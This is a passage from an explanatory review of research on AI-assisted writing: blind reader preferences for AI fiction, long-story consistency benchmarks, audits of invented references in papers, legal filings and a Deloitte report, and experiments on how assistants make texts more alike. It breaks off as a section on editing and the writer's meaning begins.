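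Trained writers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. For the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. After fine-tuning, it was 0.67 and 0.12. General readers may have agreed less because their tastes vary or because some read carelessly. Carelessness alone would push the result toward 50 percent, so it can't explain their preference for AI text. But someone working quickly through many excerpts for about $15 an hour may value easy reading more than someone reading a novel for pleasure.

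The trained writers' agreement doesn't prove they were right, either. They came from similar programs and were judging work by their peers. MFA graduates also drew up the list of seven faults. "Show, don't tell" is a standard lesson in such programs, so the studies partly measure how well a text follows the taste taught there. That taste matters much more for a literary magazine than for a notice about a library's returns box.

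### Public tests and newer models

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words on a blog and asked readers to rate each one and guess whether AI had written it. Readers couldn't reliably tell and preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers* replies that most of the stories were terrible, including human ones, and that the only competent one was by a person. If so, the test shows that AI can match weak flash fiction, a much smaller achievement than matching a good novel.

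In a larger test by *The New York Times*, more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI text. The AI passages came from Claude Opus 4.5 and the human ones from five writers, including Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel, according to SmarterX. The sample was large enough to make the percentage precise for those passages, but different passages could have changed the result. The writer Ben Mauk objected that single paragraphs taken from longer pieces don't show how literature works.

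The preferences that people expressed in these blind tests may not hold for today's models. The studies by Chakrabarty's teams used models from 2024, and Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Tests of prose by models released in 2026 are mostly automatic. NC-Bench, which includes Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026, scores models on how often they use stock AI words, but it doesn't measure whether readers would like the stories. Its scores show no steady trend between releases: GPT-5 scored 62.5 percent, GPT-5.1 49.9 percent and GPT-5.2 57.5 percent.

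### Novels and long reports

A 450-word excerpt is too short to show whether a plot stays consistent over a long story. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, which tests consistency in stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An AI model checks each story for one kind of contradiction at a time, such as in the characters, the timeline or the rules of the invented world, and has to quote the conflicting passages. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words.

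This score becomes misleading at the length of a novel. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) points out that a judge that reads 50,000 or 100,000 words at once doesn't list every contradiction. The number it reports therefore grows much more slowly than the text. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in every 10,000 words. A 100,000-word novel would contain 100, but if the judge lists only 30, the novel scores 3 per 10,000 words and looks more than three times as consistent as a short story with the same error rate. Judging the novel one chapter at a time would catch more errors within chapters but miss contradictions between them, such as a character who dies in chapter two and is alive in chapter nine.

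As a remedy, the same work proposes a program that sets an outline, writes one chapter at a time and updates a record of the story's state after each. The program can also search earlier chapters and correct mistakes. *ConWriter* (2026) likewise tracks the story's state, and tests its method on 20 stories with o4-mini, a model from 2025, as the judge. A more consistent story isn't necessarily a good one, since it can still be dull.

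Few people have the patience to judge long AI fiction, and those who do don't agree much. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), raters scored AI-written books, which averaged 49,000 words, above 4 out of 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and diversity, but their agreement was only 0.17 on a measure similar to kappa. They also rated how engaging the books were, but the paper doesn't list engagement among the strong results.

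Human and automatic scores diverge most on style. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared three ways of helping a model remember a long story. Across the 15 stories, automatic scores averaged almost six points higher than human ones, and the two had a correlation of 0.55 overall and 0.38 for style and creativity. Giving the model the full text so far produced the highest human score for a coherent world (88 out of 100) but the lowest for style and creativity (72). NarraWorld, which uses structured notes, scored 86 and 82.

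A test that shows each reader only one story can't measure how similar AI stories are to each other. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews earlier research and calls AI literature "both shallow and narrow". It cites evidence that people, unlike models, rarely come up with the same plots independently.

Long reports have had much less testing. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare 10 pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed on the better report only 58 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time and with the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. These results are encouraging for using the model as a judge, but with so few pairs, its true rate of agreement with an individual expert could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent. The comparison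 included no human reports, so it can't show whether the AI reports were well structured by human standards.

### Whether the faults come from the models or their training

Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Those qualities suit a program that answers customers' questions. Perhaps AI fiction is bad because companies train models to be assistants, and the same models could write well with different training.

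The fine-tuning experiment is the best evidence for this view. GPT-4o lost to trained writers when it was only prompted, but beat them after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning and the text generation together cost a median of $81 per author. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* instead trained a model on professional editors' changes so that it could judge prose. Using this model to choose among several edited versions of a paragraph improved the writing, and professional writers' ratings confirmed the gain. A generic model that can hardly tell good prose from bad would be of little use for making that choice.

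Asking a model for better prose doesn't seem to be enough. In the 2024 editing study, Chakrabarty and colleagues told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but the editors still found plenty of both. Giving the models 20 sample excerpts in the later experiment didn't win over the trained writers either. These results are consistent with the idea that training causes the problem, since a prompt doesn't change the model's training.

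The argument that AI fiction has limits deeper than style rests on what happens in the stories. *StoryScope* (2026) collected stories that people and five models wrote to the same 10,272 prompts, and described each by 304 narrative features. A classifier could tell the AI stories from the human ones by these features alone, without any information about style. The AI stories' narrative choices are not necessarily worse, but the result suggests that AI fiction would still be recognizable after an editor removed stock words such as "unspoken". *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) also finds that AI fiction is more predictable than professional writers' work.

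The fine-tuning experiment shows that poor sentences are not an inherent limit of the model. It doesn't show whether the model can invent a good story, because the prompt specified what should happen in each passage. To test that, researchers would have to let a fine-tuned model invent its own story and have people read it at full length.

Most users of writing assistants may not be able to use this remedy, even for sentences. At the stated price of $25 per million tokens, the cheapest author's model took nearly 900,000 tokens of training, more than most people have ever written. Authors with more text didn't get better imitations, so less text might be enough, but the experiment didn't test how much less. The models also imitated established authors, and someone who is still developing a voice has no comparable text to train a model on.

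### What blind tests leave out

Outside an experiment, readers usually know, or think they know, who wrote a text, and they use that to interpret it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read identical metaphors attributed either to a famous poet or to a computer program. When the metaphors were attributed to the poet, people found them more meaningful, understood them faster and came up with richer interpretations. A blind test hides who wrote the text, so it is a fair test of the words but a poor guide to how much someone will value a memoir or a letter of condolence, where it matters that the writer lived through the events or took the trouble to write.

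*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) raises a related worry about people who generate stories for themselves. Fiction is a way for one person to communicate with another, but when someone reads a story they had a program write, there is, in a sense, no other person communicating with them, though they may still enjoy the story.

Outside the laboratory, a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books found that those with signs of AI sold less than the others, according to Holloway in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*. Buyers may have noticed the AI and avoided it. But people who generate books quickly may also spend less on covers and advertising, so the lower sales may reflect fewer readers finding the books rather than readers disliking the prose.

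## Checks of factual accuracy and invented sources

Judges in the blind comparisons could prefer a passage without knowing whether its claims were true. That hardly matters in a story, but a report or a legal brief depends on its facts and sources. A language model can write a plausible falsehood as smoothly as a fact, so someone has to compare the text with its sources.

### Four kinds of error

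Suppose a town is preparing a report on library opening hours, and the writer has one real article, in which a researcher named Ortiz found that opening in the evening brought in more students but not more of any other group. An assistant could introduce four different errors.

| Error | What the assisted text contains | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "See Ortiz and Bell, *Evening Hours and Civic Life* (2021)." | No such work exists. |
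| Misused source | "Ortiz found that evening opening attracts working parents." | The article found an increase only among students. |
| False quotation | Ortiz calls evening opening "a lifeline for the town." | Those words aren't in the article. |
| Fact altered in rewriting | "Evening visits rose by 8 percent." | The writer's draft had "Evening visits rose from 4 to 8 percent of the total." |

A checker can identify an invented book in a minute by searching a catalog, and a false quotation by searching the article it is attributed to. Finding a misused source requires reading the article, and finding an altered fact requires comparing the new version with the draft.

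Most audits count invented sources because they are the easiest errors to count. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider the misuse of real sources more common and harder to detect than invented ones, so the published counts leave out much of the problem.

### Invented references in research papers

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Their software looked up each title in two large research catalogs, used a language model to set aside items that weren't academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real works fail such searches because of formatting errors or gaps in the catalogs, so the team counted only the increase over the failure rate before ChatGPT. This method estimates how many references are invented across the whole collection but doesn't identify which ones.

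By August 2025, an estimated 0.21 percent of references in papers on the biology preprint server bioRxiv were invented. The estimated share was 0.27 percent in journal articles in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv, which hosts mainly physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a repository for social science and law. If the trend held until December, papers added to the four collections in 2025 contained about 147,000 invented references. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones.

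Audits of conference papers are smaller but identify individual references. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by a leading AI conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero's software flagged references it couldn't find on the web or in academic databases, and its staff then checked each one. They confirmed 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers, about 1 percent of those scanned. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another began "Firstname Lastname". Others gave a real paper's title with the wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues, who searched by title, would have counted these as real.

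GPTZero, now owned by Grammarly's maker, Superhuman, sells a citation checker and, as The Decoder points out, used the analysis to promote it. This commercial interest is less of a concern than it would be for an AI-text detector, because GPTZero published the references and anyone can look them up. But it does give the company a reason to define an invented reference broadly.

Invented references have also risen steeply at other conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked suspicious entries by hand and confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

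Software that checks for invented references can be wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had reported that 17 percent of references in surveys of AI research were phantoms. Most of these were errors the software had made in extracting and classifying references. A second audit, which used the source files of 50 surveys, found a rate of about 0.14 percent. When invented references are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them, as with AI-text detectors.

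*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, which found invented references in 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. The rise is good evidence that authors were checking their references too little. But researchers probably wrote many of the early 2026 papers in 2025, with that year's models, so the figures can't show how often the models of late 2026 invent references.

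### Error rates with and without search

The rates in published papers exclude errors that authors and reviewers caught before publication. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 that found much higher rates in unchecked output, with models inventing between 19.9 and 91.4 percent of the references they suggested, depending on the model and when it was tested.

Many assistants now search the web or a document collection before answering and add what they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval. This gives the model real sources to cite, but it can still misread them. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). GPT-4 without retrieval did worse, but the tools' error rates were still far too high for a lawyer to skip checking.

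The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports more recent figures from an audit of Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with links to its sources. Haus Research checked 1,826 of its citations for facts about technology companies. In 34.7 percent of cases, the page wouldn't open or contained none of the figures cited. Citations about who runs a company had the lowest pass rate, at 44.3 percent.

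That 34.7 percent isn't a rate of false statements, since a fact can be true even if the linked page has disappeared. The audit also covered answers about companies, not long reports. The most useful test would have current models write the same long reports with and without search, and have people check every claim. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so there is no good estimate of how much search reduces errors in such reports today.

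### False citations in court

Courts provide the longest public list of failures. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI.

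Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. Charlotin includes a case if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and makes a few exceptions for cases where AI use was only alleged. Charlotin has built a reference checker and offers demonstrations of it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 by November 23, 2026. The number of decisions per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models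 and tools.

Some of this fall may be temporary. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held the previous December. If cases are assigned to quarters by decision date, Charlotin is still finding old ones, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

Vaquill, which sells legal data, counted the US entries in October 2026 and found that people without a lawyer account for 885 and lawyers for 587. It also found that most of the lawyers' entries don't identify the AI tool. ChatGPT is the most common tool in those that do, but 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers.

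These counts don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are or how many false citations go unnoticed. Suppose people submit 100,000 AI-assisted filings in a year, 1 percent contain an invented case, and courts catch a tenth of those. The database grows by 100. If the number of filings doubles and the error rate halves, it still grows by 100. If courts then catch twice as many of the errors, it grows by 200, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

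### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for penalizing welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cost 440,000 Australian dollars and appeared in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media that it was "full of fabricated references", according to the Associated Press article *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

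Emails and letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that on August 22 a journalist asked about several errors in the report. It attributed two nonexistent works to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written a real book and blog posts with similar titles. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about software design, but the article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, so it had at least three of the four kinds of error.

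The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyze computer code. Deloitte later told the finance department that it had also used AI to summarize a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, requires a model to supply whatever is missing. The employment department objected that Deloitte had described the errors as poorly transcribed references without telling it that AI was the cause. It asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11.

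Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Fortune (2025) reports that the new version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, but according to Deloitte's letter, the disclosure covers only the agreed technical work, not the citations.

In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that staff had not followed the appropriate review and oversight processes. The department also missed the errors and published the report. An outside reader knew the field well enough to doubt the references and caught the errors.

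### Two court orders withdrawn by judges

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. One was a June 30 opinion by Judge Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey in an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) lists the errors that the company's lawyers reported on July 22. The opinion attributed two invented statements to the defendants, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that didn't contain them, and stated that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed.

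The judge withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the judge's office and the school. Drafts normally went through several reviews, including a citation check, but someone had released an early draft by mistake. The office's ban on AI had been only verbal, and Neals put it in writing.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an emergency order on July 20 in a case brought by a teachers' federation. The order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted a law and cited statements by four people who didn't appear in the case, according to a second letter by Grassley (2025). Wingate replaced the order three days later. He at first called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain further.

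In October, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to gather public information about the case, and that the office had again released an early draft before the usual review. A second clerk must now review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft.

Both offices had checks, but the drafts didn't go through them, so these cases can't show whether the checks would have worked. A citation check might have caught the false quotations but not the four missing witnesses, because finding those requires comparing the order with the case file. Opposing lawyers are good at this kind of checking because they know the file and have a reason to look for mistakes, but most company reports have no such reader.

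People also make false statements about real documents without using AI. Grassley complains in his letter that the new CorMedix opinion never mentions the withdrawn one, but Neals quotes a footnote that does.

### Why reviewers miss errors, and what catches them

Invented references often combine real authors, journals and phrases, so they look right to someone who knows the field. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in invented references have published 68.8 percent more than those named in comparable real references. Reviewers may be less suspicious when they see a familiar name.

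Errors also escape spot checks because they are scattered. If 2 of a paper's 50 references are invented, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss both 81 percent of the time. Three reviewers who each do this independently will all miss them 53 percent of the time. Many reviewers check none, because their job is to judge the research. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published journal versions and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references in those preprints were still there.

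Software can check every reference rather than a small sample, and is good at finding works that don't exist. Some of it is free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project for checking court cases. However, such software needs a reliable catalog to check references against. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only in other papers' reference lists, so a quick search may appear to confirm an invented source.

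Someone has to read a source to find out whether it supports a claim. A link to the exact passage lets the checker read one paragraph instead of forty pages, and Wingate's printed cases serve much the same purpose. But the link has to work, and the checker may need the surrounding text to notice that a court was describing an argument it went on to reject.

A careless correction can leave a known error in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a court filing didn't exist. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

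## Experiments on whether assisted texts become alike

To find out whether assistants make texts more alike, researchers have to compare many texts on the same topic, some of them written with an assistant. Sameness is hard to notice in a single text, because a story with a very common plot may still be good.

### How researchers measure sameness

Most of these experiments turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A language model produces the numbers, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b,

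similarity = (a·b)/(|a||b|)

where a·b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance between two texts is 1 minus their similarity. Researchers average the distances between all pairs of texts in a group, then compare the groups with and without AI.

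Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose three people each write a story about a locked door. Each then writes it again after an assistant suggests that a letter from a dead mother lies behind the door. Readers rate the stories from 1 to 7.

| Writer | Story written alone | Vector | Rating | Story with the suggestion | Vector | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
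| Ana | A burglar breaks into an empty house | (1, 0) | 4 | A burglar breaks in and finds a letter from a dead mother | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 |
| Ben | Two sisters quarrel over a lost key | (0.8, 0.6) | 3 | Two sisters force the door and find their dead mother's letter | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| Cal | A locksmith falls in love with a customer | (0, 1) | 5 | A locksmith finds a letter from the customer's dead mother | (0.28, 0.96) | 6 |

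All six vectors have a length of 1, so the similarity of Ana's and Ben's first stories is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6, or 0.8, and their distance is 0.2. The other two distances are 0.4 and 1, so the average is 0.53. With the suggestion, the distances are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.20, and the average falls to 0.10. Every story has a higher rating than before, so each writer had a good reason to take the suggestion, but a magazine that printed all three would have three stories with the same letter in them.

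The distance measure mixes plot with wording, so a low distance doesn't show what two texts have in common. The number of pairs can also make an experiment look larger than it is. Fifty texts form 1,225 pairs, but each text appears in 49 of them, so a statistical test that treats the pairs as independent will understate the uncertainty.

### The first experiments and the pooled result

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which some people wrote a short story alone and others could get ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice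 that leaves the group worse off.

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3 (a base model), and one with suggestions from InstructGPT (a model tuned on human feedback). The software recorded every keystroke to track which text came from the writer and which from the model. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

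The researchers summarized each essay as a list of main points and measured how much the lists overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT's increase, about 8 percent, was statistically significant, which fits the explanation that preference tuning narrows a model's output. The essays became more alike because of the sentences InstructGPT contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves did not become more alike.

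In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI. On average, AI made their work more alike. The effect was small but statistically significant. It held up when they varied the analysis, and it didn't seem to come from journals favoring positive results.

Researchers usually call an effect of around 0.2 standard deviations small. At that size, a random pair of assisted texts would be more alike than a random pair of unassisted ones about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference. The change in the three stories about the door is far larger than this.

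The effect was stronger when the task limited what an idea could be about. Asking for ways to attract visitors to a particular museum, for example, limits ideas much more than asking for unusual uses of a brick. This result doesn't fully fit the theory that models converge most where many answers would be equally good. Perhaps people make varied requests of the assistant when a task is open, but nearly identical ones when it is narrow.

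### Indian and American writers

The average similarity over all pairs of texts can't show whose writing changed. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this question with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words: one each about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, received inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

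| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between an Indian's and an American's text on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier guessed the writer's country from any of the texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| How often it guessed the country from the leave emails alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indian writers who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

The emails contain no mention of food or festivals, so the classifier had to rely on subtler differences. Once people had AI suggestions, it did little better than always guessing the larger group, which would have been right about 55 percent of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. The Indian writers' vocabulary became as varied as the Americans', so a text can gain variety while texts by different people grow more alike.

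Essays written with AI also had fewer cultural details. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks but otherwise described sweets, gifts, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". An essay on biryani written without AI described the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. One written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". GPT-4o had no information about how a particular family cooks or celebrates, so it suggested phrases that would suit almost any family.

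The AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favorite food and Christmas for a festival. None of the 24 Indians writing without AI chose sushi, while 3 of the 36 with AI did. But if those three would have chosen sushi anyway, random assignment would have put them all in the AI group about 21 percent of the time. Only a slightly larger share of Indians chose Christmas with AI (5 of 36) than without it (3 of 24).

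Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted Indian texts with unassisted American texts, and then did the reverse, to find out which group's writing had moved toward the other's. AI brought the Indian texts closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the American texts closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. GPT-4o wrote 53 percent of the Indian participants' text and 42 percent of the Americans', which may account for some of that difference.

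The overall convergence is plausible, but the statistics overstate how certain it is. The main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they come from only 118 people. The evidence about lost details comes from comparing essays by different people, who may celebrate Diwali differently.

### Which part of the work a person does

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* looks for a way to divide the work between people and AI that keeps both the benefits of AI and the variety of the texts. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested this by dividing the writing of a story into stages. One contributor wrote a plan, the next turned it into a draft, and others then reviewed and revised the draft twice. People did all the work in some chains, GPT-4 Turbo did all of it in others, and in the rest people did one kind of work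 and the model did everything else. The experiment used 427 versions of stories by 333 people and the model.

| Work done by people | Diversity score (higher means more varied) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Both revisions | 0.40 |
| The plan | 0.36 |
| The first draft | 0.28 |
| Both reviews | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

The all-AI stories could be very similar. For example, two separate chains each produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter. Using a human plan closed about half the gap in diversity between the all-AI and all-human stories, because the model mostly kept the plan's events and changed the wording. Human drafts started out about as varied as drafts based on a human plan, but lost nearly twice as much of their variety when the model revised them.

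Raters scored the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. Stories revised by humans scored 4.54, and stories planned by humans scored close to the all-AI ones. Li and colleagues therefore recommend human planning as the best compromise. But with only about 24 chains of each kind, neither the human-planned nor the human-revised stories differed significantly from the all-AI stories in rated creativity, so the advantage of planning over revising is uncertain.

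Someone who has a writing agent draft a document and then only comments on it is doing what the reviewers did, and the reviewers added almost no variety. Someone who types a one-line request also contributes less than the planners, who had to write at least 60 words. However, the experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a low temperature. Raising the temperature or giving each copy of the model a different persona made its stories more varied, but still less varied than the human ones.

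### Two assistants, or a better prompt

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second assistant would help. The 247 participants wrote two essays, one argumentative and one creative, with five minutes for each. Some had no AI, some could chat with either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and others had both, each with a different role. In the creative essay, for example, one assistant concentrated on imagination and the other on structure. The assistants gave short feedback and suggestions, and the participants did the writing.

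The average similarity of the ideas in the essays was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase was statistically significant with one assistant but not with two. The difference between one and two assistants fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), so the experiment only suggests that adding a second assistant reduced similarity. It also can't show whether any reduction came from the second model or from the specialized roles, since one assistant could take both roles in turn. Participants with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

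Essay quality improved with either arrangement. Similarity rose by only 0.013 with one assistant, but the rise is notable because the assistants were giving advice. In the experiment by Padmakumar and He, the model's own sentences made the essays more alike, whereas here people seem to have taken up similar ideas and put them into their own words.

The wording of a request may also matter. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays using each of three prompts. The first only asked it to improve the essay. The second asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs, and the third let it rewrite the essay in its own way. A second model, GPT-5, scored the results on features such as cohesion and depth of argument.

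All three prompts made the essays more alike in cohesion, cutting the variance in their scores by 68 to 78 percent. With the simple request, the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. The simple request also cut the variance in depth of argument by 47 percent, but the detailed instructions increased it by 89 percent. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that a specific prompt can reverse homogenization.

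That conclusion goes too far, because similar scores don't mean similar essays. If every student learned to connect paragraphs well, the cohesion scores would converge without any loss of ideas. GPT-5-mini could also have added the same counterargument to hundreds of essays and still left their depth scores varied. No students used AI in the experiment, so nobody could reject a change. Measuring the distances between the rewritten essays would show whether the detailed prompt kept their content more varied.

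Writers may also need a reason to be different. An advertising writer might lose a client by making the same point as many other people, but someone paid a fixed fee for a short essay loses nothing by doing so. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the incentives for diversity, apparently the first to do so with people using generative AI.

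### Whether reasoning converges too

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, argues that AI is making people's perspectives and reasoning more alike, as well as their wording. It starts from the premise that variety is valuable, and cites research in which groups of people who reasoned in different ways outperformed groups of the most able individuals.

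Some researchers argue that language models give a much narrower range of responses than people do. When GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times, its answers varied less than people's and were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. People who write with a model often accept a continuation that seems good enough instead of working out their own, so they may adopt its reasoning along with its words. Their texts then help train later models, which strengthens the common patterns.

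People have worried about new technology in this way since Plato, who feared that writing would weaken memory. Sourati and colleagues reply that language models differ from books, schools and search engines because a chatbot can supply the finished reasoning, whereas a student has to absorb a method of reasoning from a book and adapts it along the way. They also accept that some standardization is useful, since it makes coordination easier and can reduce prejudice against nonstandard dialects.

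The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that people produce somewhat more similar texts and ideas while they have an assistant, usually in tasks that take minutes. This doesn't establish that people reason more alike, because two people can reach the same idea by different reasoning, or use the same suggestion to argue for opposite conclusions. To show that reasoning had converged, researchers would have to let people use assistants for months, take the assistants away, and test whether those people solved new problems in more similar ways than a control group. Sourati and colleagues say that such long-term studies are lacking. De Rooij and Biskjaer report signs that the similarity may persist after people stop working with AI, but call this only a possibility.

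A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. Suppose 1,000 people estimate something and their errors are independent, so that averaging cancels most of them out. If a shared influence gives their errors a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as that of

1,000/(1 + 999ρ)

independent people. With ρ at 0.05, that is about 20 people. But people already share newspapers, schools and friends, so their errors were correlated before chatbots existed. If AI raised ρ from 0.05 to 0.06, the number would fall only from about 20 to 16. The similarity scores in these experiments can't be converted into ρ, because two essays can resemble each other without being wrong about the same things.

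AI may also affect people who don't use it. In a University of Southern California interview reported in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati describes feeling "a pressure to align" if many people nearby spoke and thought in a certain way. If that happens, the experiments will understate the effect, because the participants who write without an assistant will already have picked up some features of AI writing.

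## Experiments on whether editing changes the writer's meaning and voice

An assistant can also misrepresent a writer, even if the text doesn't resemble anyone else's. To detect this, researchers need to know what the text would have conveyed without help. Some compare what people write with and without a model, while others compare an edited text with the writer's own version.

### Neutral essays about money and happiness

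Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini to use as they liked, while the other 45 wrote alone. The researchers then classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40 percent of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users.

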